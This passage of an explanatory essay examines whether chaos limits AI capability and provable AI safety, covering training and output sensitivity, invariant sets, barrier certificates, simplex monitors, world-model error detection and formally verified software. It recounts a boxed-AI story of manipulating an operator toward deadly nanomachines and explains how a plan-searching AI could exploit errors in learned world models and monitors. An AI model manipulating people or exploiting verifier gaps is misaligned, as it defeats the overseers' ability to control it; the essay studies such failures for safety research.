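AI models may also be the wrong tool for testing Lorenz's 1969 argument, which depends on very small errors growing rapidly at first. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, a 2026 paper on four recent AI weather models, reports that errors in the models spread to larger scales as expected, but that the models have difficulty reproducing this rapid early growth.

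Less detailed forecasts can reach further ahead. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states cancels some of the errors, and according to Vonich and Hakim, such averages keep some skill for about 23 days. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, October 2026) reports on a model said to challenge 50 years of chaos theory. If the model forecasts averages, such as whether a week will be warmer than usual, its forecasts don't conflict with a two-week limit on predicting the weather at a particular place and hour.

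### What chaos implies about superintelligence

Heninger's pinball calculation was part of an investigation with Aysja Johnson. They infer that there is a low limit on how well even an unlimited intelligence could do at tasks that depend on predicting a chaotic system in detail. AI Impacts applies this to a story about an AI locked in a box. The AI says something that makes its operator speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories for deadly nanomachines. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain would at some point pass through something chaotic.

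AI Impacts also suggests that people may be harder to manipulate than some expect. If parts of a brain are chaotic, an AI couldn't test its arguments on an accurate simulation of a particular person, because the simulation would stop matching the person within about a second. But AI Impacts still thinks it unlikely that people with the help of narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

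Critics accept that the ball is unpredictable but deny that this limits a good player. Heninger himself notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the chaotic part of the table, so they can score highly without predicting 12 bounces. Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time. A player who cared only about the score might use a magnet or tamper with the machine.

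The critics also object that the argument would apply equally to humans. People can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they have travelled to the moon and designed vaccines. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better, one would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns worth using, and chaos theory gives no reason to believe they have.

The critics have the stronger argument. Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of events that nobody can correct along the way, but a capable agent can usually choose a different plan. Manipulating people doesn't require simulating their brains, since con artists do it without that. Similarly, people trying to keep an AI safe may not need to predict exactly what it will do if they can keep correcting it.

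### Small changes in training

AI training may itself be sensitive to small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image-recognition networks on the same data in the same order, with all randomness removed, and slightly changed one copy at a chosen point in training. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. The researchers checked this by blending the two copies' weights. Blends of networks with the same solution work about as well as the originals, but these blends did worse.

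The same change had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. The distance between the copies also didn't grow exponentially, so the error formula doesn't describe it and the comparison with Lorenz's butterfly is loose. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the comparison more support. In its experiments, the networks learned fastest at a step size where almost every starting point had a positive Lyapunov exponent, at least locally. The two findings are compatible because differences can grow exponentially for a while without doing so throughout training.

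Most research on language models instead compares runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights, the order of the data or both. Changing the seed is a large change, so these comparisons measure how much the results depend on chance, not the effect of a tiny disturbance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 runs, ten for each of five sizes of small language model. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs, but agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. At that level, two models would choose the same answer to a four-option question about 62% of the time.

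It isn't clear whether larger models are more consistent across training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller ones never did. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. But in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy varied greatly between runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the data order was fixed.

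Safety can also vary with the random seed used in training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five versions of a small Llama model that had the same further training with different seeds. In the most extreme case, their scores on a test of harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems, includes the questions of how disturbances steer a training run towards one kind of outcome or another, and whether developers could detect this early enough to intervene.

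A proof about training therefore shouldn't depend on predicting the exact weights. It could cover every network that training might plausibly produce, or developers could wait and prove something about the finished network.

### Small changes in a model's answers

A finished language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, partly because it usually picks each token at random. Answers can vary even at a *temperature* of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, because rounding makes a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once.

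Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In one run, one model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. For one small reasoning model on a mathematics contest, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. The variation on this contest disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

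Errors build up less steadily in a language model than in pinball. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made extremely small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. Most had no effect on the model's final internal state, but a few made it jump. Two slightly different states also usually lead to the same word. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), the internal states of two runs drew closer while their words matched, then separated quickly after the first word that differed.

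A model's internal state can be chaotic while its output is regular. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a small model that received its own probabilities as input instead of a chosen word. The most probable token repeated the same seven-step cycle for 2,000 steps, while the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so tiny differences in the state doubled about every eight steps. The next token was easy to predict even though predicting the exact state would soon have been impossible. The setup was artificial, but it shows that the property people care about can be predictable when the state isn't.

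Deliberate randomness probably accounts for more of the variation in safety tests than rounding does. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a model's decision to refuse or comply with the same request flipped 19.4% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% at a temperature of zero. Developers can make a model's answers repeatable by using special software to remove the variation that remains at zero, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that such methods are usually slower. Changing a word in the prompt can still produce a very different answer, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover every such change.

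### Good outcomes over the long run

Even a system that never causes any of the harms listed in its specification could have bad effects centuries later. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea which actions have the best consequences overall, because small acts affect who is born and so change every later generation. In his example, a bandit spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that people can still choose sensibly despite this kind of ignorance. The bandit has no more reason to expect a tyrant if he spares the woman than if he kills her, so these possibilities cancel when he compares the two acts. Greaves saw a harder problem where people have specific reasons to expect large long-term effects in both directions and can't tell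 how to weigh them. Releasing a powerful AI system probably poses this harder problem, since it could speed up medicine and also concentrate power. No proof, test or other method can show that such a decision will turn out well over centuries, so this limit doesn't make other methods preferable to proof. It does make it sensible to try to prove something more limited, such as that people will remain able to correct the system when its effects turn out badly.

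## Guarantees that do not depend on exact prediction

Andrew Dickson argues that safety proofs about the physical world need very good measurements. In a passage that Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he writes that a guarantee would require "sufficiently detailed and complete initial conditions data", meaning measurements of the starting state of everything relevant. Such data can be extremely hard to collect. In 2024, Google scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which filled 1.4 petabytes. If the system is also chaotic, even very good data soon stop helping to predict its behaviour.

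Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. But they reject the claim that chaos makes a good enough world model impossible, arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can build accurate models of it too.

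The argument about reliable plans is weak. A plan can succeed by keeping to the predictable parts of the world, as a good pinball player does, but a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. An AI can also do harm that neither it nor anyone else predicted.

Ammann's better answer is that a model would need complete initial data to predict a single future, but not to set a bound on what can happen. A simple chaotic equation shows that she is right and how such a bound can fail.

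### A chaotic equation with a one-line proof

The *logistic map* is a rule for turning one number into the next. Biologists have used it as a simple model of how an animal population changes from year to year. In its best-known form, the rule is

*next x = 4x(1 − x).*

Repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x), starting from 0.3, gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. If x is written as sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. An error of one ten-billionth of a radian grows to 0.86 radians in 33 steps. Because x goes from 0 to 1 as the angle increases by 1.57 radians, an error that large makes the forecast useless.

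Yet one line proves that x stays between 0 and 1 forever:

*If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then 4x(1 − x) = 1 − (2x − 1)², which also lies between 0 and 1.*

The proof uses only the fact that x starts in this range, not the value of x. So Dickson's claim is not true in general, even for chaotic systems.

One can also predict how often x takes each value. *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence* (2024) states the standard result that if the starting point is drawn at random from any probability density, the distribution of x converges to one fixed distribution. In that distribution, x is below 0.1 about 20% of the time. But this is an average-case result, and someone who could choose the starting point could pick exactly 0.75, which the rule leaves unchanged.

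If the 4 becomes 4.01, an increase of 0.25%, the rule takes 0.5 to 1.0025, which is just outside the range. The next value is −0.01, and x then falls faster and faster, reaching −155 at the seventh step. The starting points between about 0.475 and 0.525, which are 5% of the total, all leave the range at the first step. Another 3.5% land in that interval at the first step and leave at the second. About half have left after 20 steps, and more than 99% after 200.

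Some starting points never leave. For example, 0 and a point near 0.7506 both stay where they are. *On the dynamics of skew tent maps* (2017) describes the points that remain as a *Cantor set*, a kind of infinitely fine dust, and notes that all other points go to minus infinity. *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion* (2008) uses a simpler map to show why so little is left. That map loses a third of the surviving points at every step, so after n steps the survivors have a total length of (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

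So the bound holds however little anyone knows about x, but a tiny error in the model can destroy it. Measuring the starting point more precisely wouldn't help, but a margin would. With 3.75 in place of 4, the rule is still chaotic, but x never rises above 0.9375, and the proof that it stays between 0 and 1 survives an error of up to 6% in the 3.75. An engineer who could influence that number would keep it well below 4. If the engineer could only measure it, as 4.00 give or take 0.01, they should find that the proof fails, because the true value could be above 4.

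### Invariant sets, barriers and reachable sets

The range from 0 to 1 is an invariant set, like the three allowed states of the hoist. An invariant set proves a system safe if it contains every possible starting state and no forbidden one.

The same method works for Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid. Take the squared distance of the fluid's state from the point (0, 0, 38):

*V = x² + y² + (z − 38)².*

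Lorenz's equations then give the rate at which V changes:

*dV/dt = −20x² − 2y² − (16/3)(z − 19)² + 5776/3.*

The only positive term is the constant, about 1,925. Calculus shows that the negative terms outweigh it wherever V is above 1,541. At a distance of 40 from the centre, V is 1,600, so the state always moves inwards there and can never leave the ball of that radius once inside. This holds even though nobody can forecast where in the ball the state will be a long time from now.

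The function V − 1,600 is an example of a *barrier certificate*, a function that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every forbidden state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. The system would have to cross zero to reach a forbidden state, and it can't because the function is decreasing there. The proof still holds if the 28 in Lorenz's equations is raised by 0.25%, whereas the same change to the logistic map's 4 invalidated the proof for that map.

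Finding a barrier certificate can take a lot of ingenuity, but checking this one takes only a few lines of algebra. For ARIA's programme, Ammann wants AI to search for certificates and a small, trusted program to check them. For complicated systems, the certificate may itself be a trained neural network. Checking it then involves the usual difficulties of verifying neural networks, though it may be small enough to make this feasible.

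A computer that controls a machine measures its state only at intervals, so the machine could briefly enter a forbidden state between measurements without being detected. For example, a drone that flies at 10 metres per second and takes 100 measurements a second moves 10 centimetres between them. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), a paper on invariant sets for machines under AI control, therefore adds a margin around the set and requires the enlarged set to avoid every forbidden state. The paper suggests dropping the margin, as an empirical shortcut, when the measurements are frequent enough. That may be sensible engineering, but it is no longer strictly a proof that the machine avoids the forbidden states.

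When engineers can't find an invariant set, they can calculate *reachable sets* instead. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system could be in at that time, for every allowed starting state and input. The system is safe for as long as none of these sets contains a forbidden state. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) notes that nobody can compute the exact set for nonlinear systems in general. Its method replaces the equations with simpler ones and adds a bound on the resulting error, which gives an overapproximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others.

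### How an overapproximation grows until it excludes nothing

Overapproximations can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (Spandl, 2010) studies computer calculations that track the logistic map's x as a range. The obvious method multiplies the lowest possible values of x and 1 − x together, then does the same with the highest. With the rule 4x(1 − x), this makes the range exactly four times wider at every step. A range one millionth wide grows to the whole interval from 0 to 1 in ten steps, while real errors grow only about a thousandfold.

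The method ignores the fact that x and 1 − x depend on the same number, as it did with the neural network that subtracted a value from itself. This error can make the calculated range far too wide even when the system isn't chaotic. With 2 in place of 4, every starting point strictly between 0 and 1 converges to 0.5. But if x starts between 0.4 and 0.6, the method gives a range of 0.32 to 0.72 after one step and about 0.18 to 0.98 after two.

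Spandl also tried writing the rule so that x appears only once, which for this example gives ½ − 2(x − ½)². The same starting range now gives 0.48 to 0.5 after one step and 0.4992 to 0.5 after two. Both calculations are sound and describe the same system, but only the second gives useful bounds.

Systems with several variables have a related problem, called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose a program encloses all possible states in an upright square, and the system rotates the states by 45 degrees and shrinks them by 10% at each step. An upright square has to be about 41% wider than the rotated one to contain it, so the enclosure grows by 27% at each step despite the shrinkage. After 20 steps it is about 125 times its original width, while the true set has shrunk to about an eighth of its width. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) examines ways to counteract this growth, such as choosing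 a better shape for the enclosure.

Better methods can't remove the spread that comes from chaos itself. With the rule 4x(1 − x), any starting range, however narrow, eventually covers everything from 0 to 1, and a range one millionth wide typically takes about 20 steps. From then on, even a perfect calculation of the reachable set shows only that x stays between 0 and 1. One can therefore prove that x stays below 1.1, but not that it stays below 0.9, because from almost every starting point x eventually exceeds 0.9.

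### Measuring and correcting at every step

In the cases discussed so far, nobody intervenes once the system starts. *Feedback*, which means repeatedly measuring the system and correcting it, can stop errors from building up.

Suppose someone wants to keep the logistic map's x close to 0.75. A small deviation e becomes −2e − 4e² at the next step, so it roughly doubles and changes sign. With a starting error of 0.001 and no corrections, x would be about 0.25 away after eight steps. Now suppose a controller measures x after every step, with an error of at most 0.001, and moves it back by the measured deviation. Each correction leaves x within 0.001 of the target, so the next step takes it at most 0.002004 away before the controller corrects it again, however long this continues.

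Feedback also compensates for error in the model. If the true number is 4.01 and the controller is not adjusted for it, the same corrections still keep x within 0.004 of 0.75 forever. Without them, x would eventually go to minus infinity from almost every starting point.

The controller has to measure often enough and make strong enough corrections. If it measured only every eighth step, the deviation could reach 0.25 in between. If its corrections were too weak to undo an error before the error doubled again, x would drift away however good the measurements were. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grow. No one can push the weather hard enough to keep a hurricane from forming.

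### A simple controller that can always take over

An AI system that controls a machine may be too complicated for anyone to prove that its corrections are good. Engineers can work around this with a *simplex* design, which pairs the AI system with a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches control between them.

Suppose an AI drives a cart towards a wall, and the backup controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop. Its state is *recoverable* if the wall is at least that far away.

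Ten times a second, the monitor calculates what would happen if the AI accelerated as hard as it could, also at 2 metres per second squared, until the next check. At 10 metres per second and 28 metres from the wall, the cart would end up 26.99 metres away. It would then be moving at 10.2 metres per second and need 26.01 metres to stop, so the AI keeps control. From 27 metres, it would end up 25.99 metres away, slightly less than it needs to stop, so the monitor brakes.

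The recoverable states form an invariant set, because braking never takes the cart out of the set, and the AI has control only when no action it could take before the next check would take the cart out. A cart that starts in a recoverable state therefore never hits the wall, and showing this doesn't require proving anything about the AI.

This answers another of Dickson's objections, that guarantees would cover only short periods and so have little practical use. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which the monitor has to look only about two steps ahead, but the guarantee lasts as long as the system runs. ARIA's programme may also try this approach. Ammann lists, among the programme's possible applications, systems in which one proof covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup together.

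The design depends on a safe fallback. The cart can stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state first. Some actions have no fallback, because no backup controller can recall a virus once it has spread or a message once millions of people have read it. Kosoy calls these irreversible steps "traps," and a monitor has to block them unless someone has proved in advance that they are safe.

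It is also unclear what a recoverable state would be for a chatbot. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes treating a conversation like a robot, as a changing system with permitted states and actions. But according to the paper, nobody fully knows how conversations develop or which states are safe. Robotics has methods for reasoning about an approximate set of safe states, but researchers haven't yet applied them systematically to large general-purpose models.

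### Noticing that the model is wrong

The cart's monitor relies on a model of the brakes and the floor. If the floor is wet, the cart may need more than v²/4 metres to stop. To catch such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also comparing the world model's predictions with the sensor readings, and switching to the backup when they differ.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this idea on robots that use a learned world model. A *safety filter* predicts the result of each action and overrides actions that look dangerous. In one simulation, a car had learned from 1,500 journeys, none of which included a slippery area where it would travel 1.5 times as fast. When the researchers added one, the standard filters reacted too late and the car hit an obstacle.

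Two of those filters had ways to adapt to doubtful predictions. One measured disagreement among several learned predictors, but they all made similar mistakes, so the disagreement stayed low until the crash. The other checked whether its own safety estimates were consistent, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong model. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compared each prediction with the next camera image. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery area. The filter then assumed the worst state within a certain distance of its prediction and steered away in time.

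They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, using recordings of good and bad throws. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs.

The method comes with a theorem that limits how often the prediction error exceeds the distance the filter allows for. With the settings in one simulated task, there is at least a 95% chance that the share of steps where this happens is at most 30% plus a term that shrinks over time. The theorem assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the calibration data. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It can't prevent an accident if no error shows up beforehand.

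*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through the sensors, the system's memory or the way it evaluates plans. A model that is right about almost everything could also still be wrong about a hazard, such as a wet patch of floor.

### How quickly small model errors add up

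Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model whose chance of error is at most e at each step, and give (1 − e)ⁿ as a lower bound on its chance of making no error in n steps. The bound falls quickly as n grows. With e = 0.001, it is 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000.

This formula holds only if e limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If e limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the safe bound is 1 − ne, which also gives 0.90 after 100 steps but falls to zero after 1,000. Either bound may be too pessimistic, because errors often occur in the same runs. For example, if one factory in a thousand has a wet floor and the model is right about all the others, the chance of an error is one in a thousand however long the cart runs.

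Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. Renewing the approval improves the odds only if the new check uses what people have observed since the last one to find and correct errors in the model. Otherwise, ten periods of 100 steps, each with a 0.90 chance of going well, have the same 0.37 chance of all going well as one period of 1,000 steps.

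### An optimiser that looks for the errors

The bound also assumes that the AI's choices don't make errors more likely. Suppose the world model wrongly rates one plan in a thousand as safe. If the AI picked a plan at random, e would be 0.001. But suppose it compares 10,000 plans and submits the one with the best score. The model will misjudge about ten of them, and the chance that it misjudges none is about 1 in 22,000. If dangerous shortcuts tend to be faster or cheaper than safe plans, the best-scoring plan will probably be one of the ten, which puts the real value of e close to 1.

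A wide search for plans that score well is enough to cause this, even if the AI isn't hostile and doesn't know that the model is wrong. The formula is still correct, but a value of e measured on ordinary plans is the wrong number to put into it. Specifications have the same weakness, known as Goodhart's law, so Dalrymple and colleagues would use only ones that a system can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing by optimizing further. This reduces the incentive to exploit the specification, but the AI still has a reason to look for the fastest or least resource-intensive plan the verifier will accept.

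Sound overapproximation is a much better defence. If the world model allows everything the world can do, any plan with a valid proof is safe, however long the search. A learned model with rare errors doesn't offer this protection, because a search can find those errors. Monitors help against errors that show up gradually, but a monitor that relies on a learned model can also have errors that the AI could find.

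### Where the method's supporters expect it to work

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the method suits areas "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", which still leaves room for some chaos. Logistic maps and heated fluids show that chaos alone doesn't rule out a proof. Electrical grids, which she considers suitable, depend on chaotic weather wherever they use wind power. But operators can run a grid without knowing how hard the wind will blow in two weeks. They can measure the grid continuously, and they need enough reserve power to cover the largest drop in wind power that could occur before they can respond.

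The climate is a much harder case, because measurements take years to show whether an intervention is working, and some of the damage may be permanent. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless included it among their examples in 2024, describing an AI that would design ways to stabilise the climate and verify that they work without harming ecosystems. Ammann's plan of May 2026 instead lists climate and weather under scientific modelling, where the work may involve "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could show that the parts of a climate model don't contradict each other, but not that a plan to cool the planet would be safe.

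## How formally verified systems have fared in use

People have attacked, tested and audited verified software for more than fifteen years. Most of the faults they found were in parts that were assumed correct rather than proved. AI can now write such proofs at a small fraction of the old cost, so what a proof covers matters more than before.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what a mathematical specification requires. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put the effort at about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. That is 435 lines per person-year. At the same rate, the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 90,000 person-years.

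The proof also uncovered 144 faults in the C code, beyond the 16 that earlier testing had found. It relied on the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware all being correct. For some processors, a later proof about the compiled code removed the need to trust the compiler.

The best-known later failure came from the hardware. The Meltdown attack of 2018 let programs on many Intel processors read memory that the kernel had put off limits, and it affected seL4 as well as other kernels. seL4's developers had to hide the kernel's memory from ordinary programs while those programs ran. The C code still met its specification, but the processor leaked information in a way that the proof's model of the hardware didn't include.

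Keles writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert both had bugs. Lawrence Paulson has observed that bugs don't turn up in the verified code. Both claims can be true because the two systems also contain or depend on unverified code.

### Attacks on a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether verified software could withstand skilled attackers. At the start, a team of professional hackers easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. After engineers rebuilt its software, using seL4 to separate the parts and a programming language that rules out common memory errors, the hackers tried again and failed to take it over.

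Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, was a harder test. The hackers started with control of the computer partition that ran the camera and had six weeks to reach the flight controls. They could crash the camera's software but couldn't break out of the partition.

The theorem about seL4 predicted this result. The kernel's proof covers whatever a program in one partition might do, so it didn't matter that the camera software was unverified and that attackers controlled it. The same design could contain an unverified AI system, provided that the harm to prevent is access to a particular part of the machine.

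HACMS didn't prove that the helicopter would fly safely. Isolation doesn't stop somebody from jamming the radio or sending false satellite-navigation signals, and much of the software had weaker guarantees than the kernel. Six weeks of failed attacks by one team can't show that no attack exists, but they do show that the proof's assumptions held up against people paid to find a way around them.

### CompCert under random testing

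A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can put errors into a correct program. The CompCert compiler, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues began developing in 2005, comes with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program allows. In early versions, the proof did not cover all of the front end, which reads and simplifies the source code.

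In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

The researchers also found six cases where CompCert silently produced wrong code, all from its unverified front end. In one, it treated a comparison between signed numbers as unsigned, so the compiled program returned 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for an offset between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert produced an offset of −44,432 because its model of the instruction had no limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the number, as the developers had assumed it would.

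Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. The researchers tested the new version on random programs for about six years of processor time and never found it generating wrong code. This is strong evidence for verification, since they had found wrong code from every other compiler they tested this way. Random programs might still miss a rare fault.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

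A distributed system keeps data consistent across several computers, even when some of them crash or messages arrive late. In their 2017 paper *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported finding 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and files | 11 | A crash while saving a snapshot could destroy stored data |
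| Specification | 3 | It didn't require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | An interruption could make an incorrect program appear verified |

No bugs were found in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. The proofs mainly covered these protocols, which are notoriously easy to get wrong.

IronFleet's specification did not require the program to handle each request only once. This omission was easy to miss because the program did so anyway. But a programmer could have changed the program to count a single bank deposit twice, and the proof would still have succeeded.

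The CompCert and Fonseca studies together found 24 bugs of these kinds, none of which contradicted a correctly checked theorem. The sample is small, and leading experts built all four systems. Advocates of proving AI safe can still say that proofs worked where people applied them. Critics can say that 11 of the 16 bugs in the Fonseca study came from wrong assumptions about networks and files, which are far better documented than anything a world model for AI would have to describe.

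### The Perseverance landing

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars on 18 February 2021. During the descent, its vision system compared camera images with a stored map to steer it away from hazards. According to Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*, the rover relied solely on this system for 20 seconds.

Hupcey's *Pro Tip* describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) checked the design of the system's circuits. Even good random simulations can't reach every state of such a design, so the engineers also used a tool that checks a property for every allowed input. Hupcey, whose employer Siemens sells the tool, says the result was a design free of bugs "in all legal input scenarios". More exactly, the design had the properties the engineers wrote down, as long as it received only inputs they allowed.

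*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's example of the rover, in which he describes this as a guarantee about software. It was about a circuit design, so it was even narrower than he suggests. It didn't cover the parachute, the wind or whether the map was right. JPL relied on testing for the system as a whole, and Andrew Johnson, who led its development, said everyone on the team had been tense for months before the landing.

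About half of all missions to Mars have failed, as critics sometimes point out, but that figure includes many Soviet and American launches from the 1960s and 1970s. NASA has landed nine of the ten large craft it has tried to land, so the historical rate was a poor estimate of the risk that Perseverance faced. It also doesn't measure what share of that risk a proof removed.

The exception, Mars Polar Lander, was lost in December 1999. A JPL review board concluded that the most probable cause was a false touchdown signal from sensors in the legs, triggered when the legs unfolded high above the ground. The software would have stored that signal and shut the engines off about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that unfolding could cause false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Engineers might well have been able to prove that the program met those requirements, and the craft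 would still have crashed.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

For a long time, cost was the main reason so little software was formally verified. In 2025, an engineer at the verification company Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's AI model Claude could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed him as a project manager. In 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

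The project began with fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers already use to feed random data to a library and see whether it crashes. Theorem's software combined each harness and its library into one program and automatically produced a theorem stating that the program never fails. Claude wrote the proof, and a small checker in the proof assistant Rocq verified it. The theorem has this form:

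*For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.*

The proofs cover 239 such programs. Each runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, and the model includes every response Linux might give and every way it might lay out memory. Some harnesses check for more than crashes, for example that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

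A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. Nobody has to read them, but people do have to trust the harness, the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer the checker runs on. Most servers and phones don't use RISC-V processors, so the proof doesn't cover their copy of a library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first proof of a similar kind for a Linux program on x86 processors, which are common in servers and harder to model than RISC-V.

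Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML documents. When a bug blocked a proof, Claude changed the library and proved the theorem for the corrected version. The theorem doesn't apply to copies of the old version that are still in use.

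These few weeks aren't comparable with the twenty person-years spent on seL4, because the theorems are very different. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a particular program doesn't crash.

### A function that fails on the second call

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification for a library. In their invented example, a function that reads data in chunks mistakenly limits each read to the total length rather than to the data that remains.

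Suppose the data are 64 bytes long and a program tries to read 40 bytes twice. The first read works and leaves 24 bytes. On the second, the function checks the request against the full 64 bytes, so it copies 40 bytes and goes 16 bytes past the end. Because the harness reads only once, Claude's method could prove that the harness never crashes, even though an ordinary program that uses the library correctly would hit the bug.

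Adam Chlipala argued that even a weak theorem about a program rules out a buffer overflow. That is true of a theorem about a whole program, such as the test harness. But the harness is used only for testing, and the theorem doesn't carry over to the programs people do use.

The gap is large in real libraries too. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the fuzz harnesses referenced only 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. For varnish, a large web cache, the figure was 0.7%. Even a harness that references every function may call them in only one order.

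They had AI agents write new harnesses that turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that follows the library's rules. On average, 89.3% of the functions appear in these harnesses. Proving them is harder because a sequence can be arbitrarily long, so the proof needs an invariant, like the one for the two motors. For the reading function, the invariant is that the position never passes the end of the data. The faulty version breaks it by moving to position 80 when the data ends at 64.

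Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge but haven't proved them. They left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each have more than 2,000 functions, because people couldn't properly review harnesses of that size as specifications, a problem that arose before anyone had tried to find a proof.

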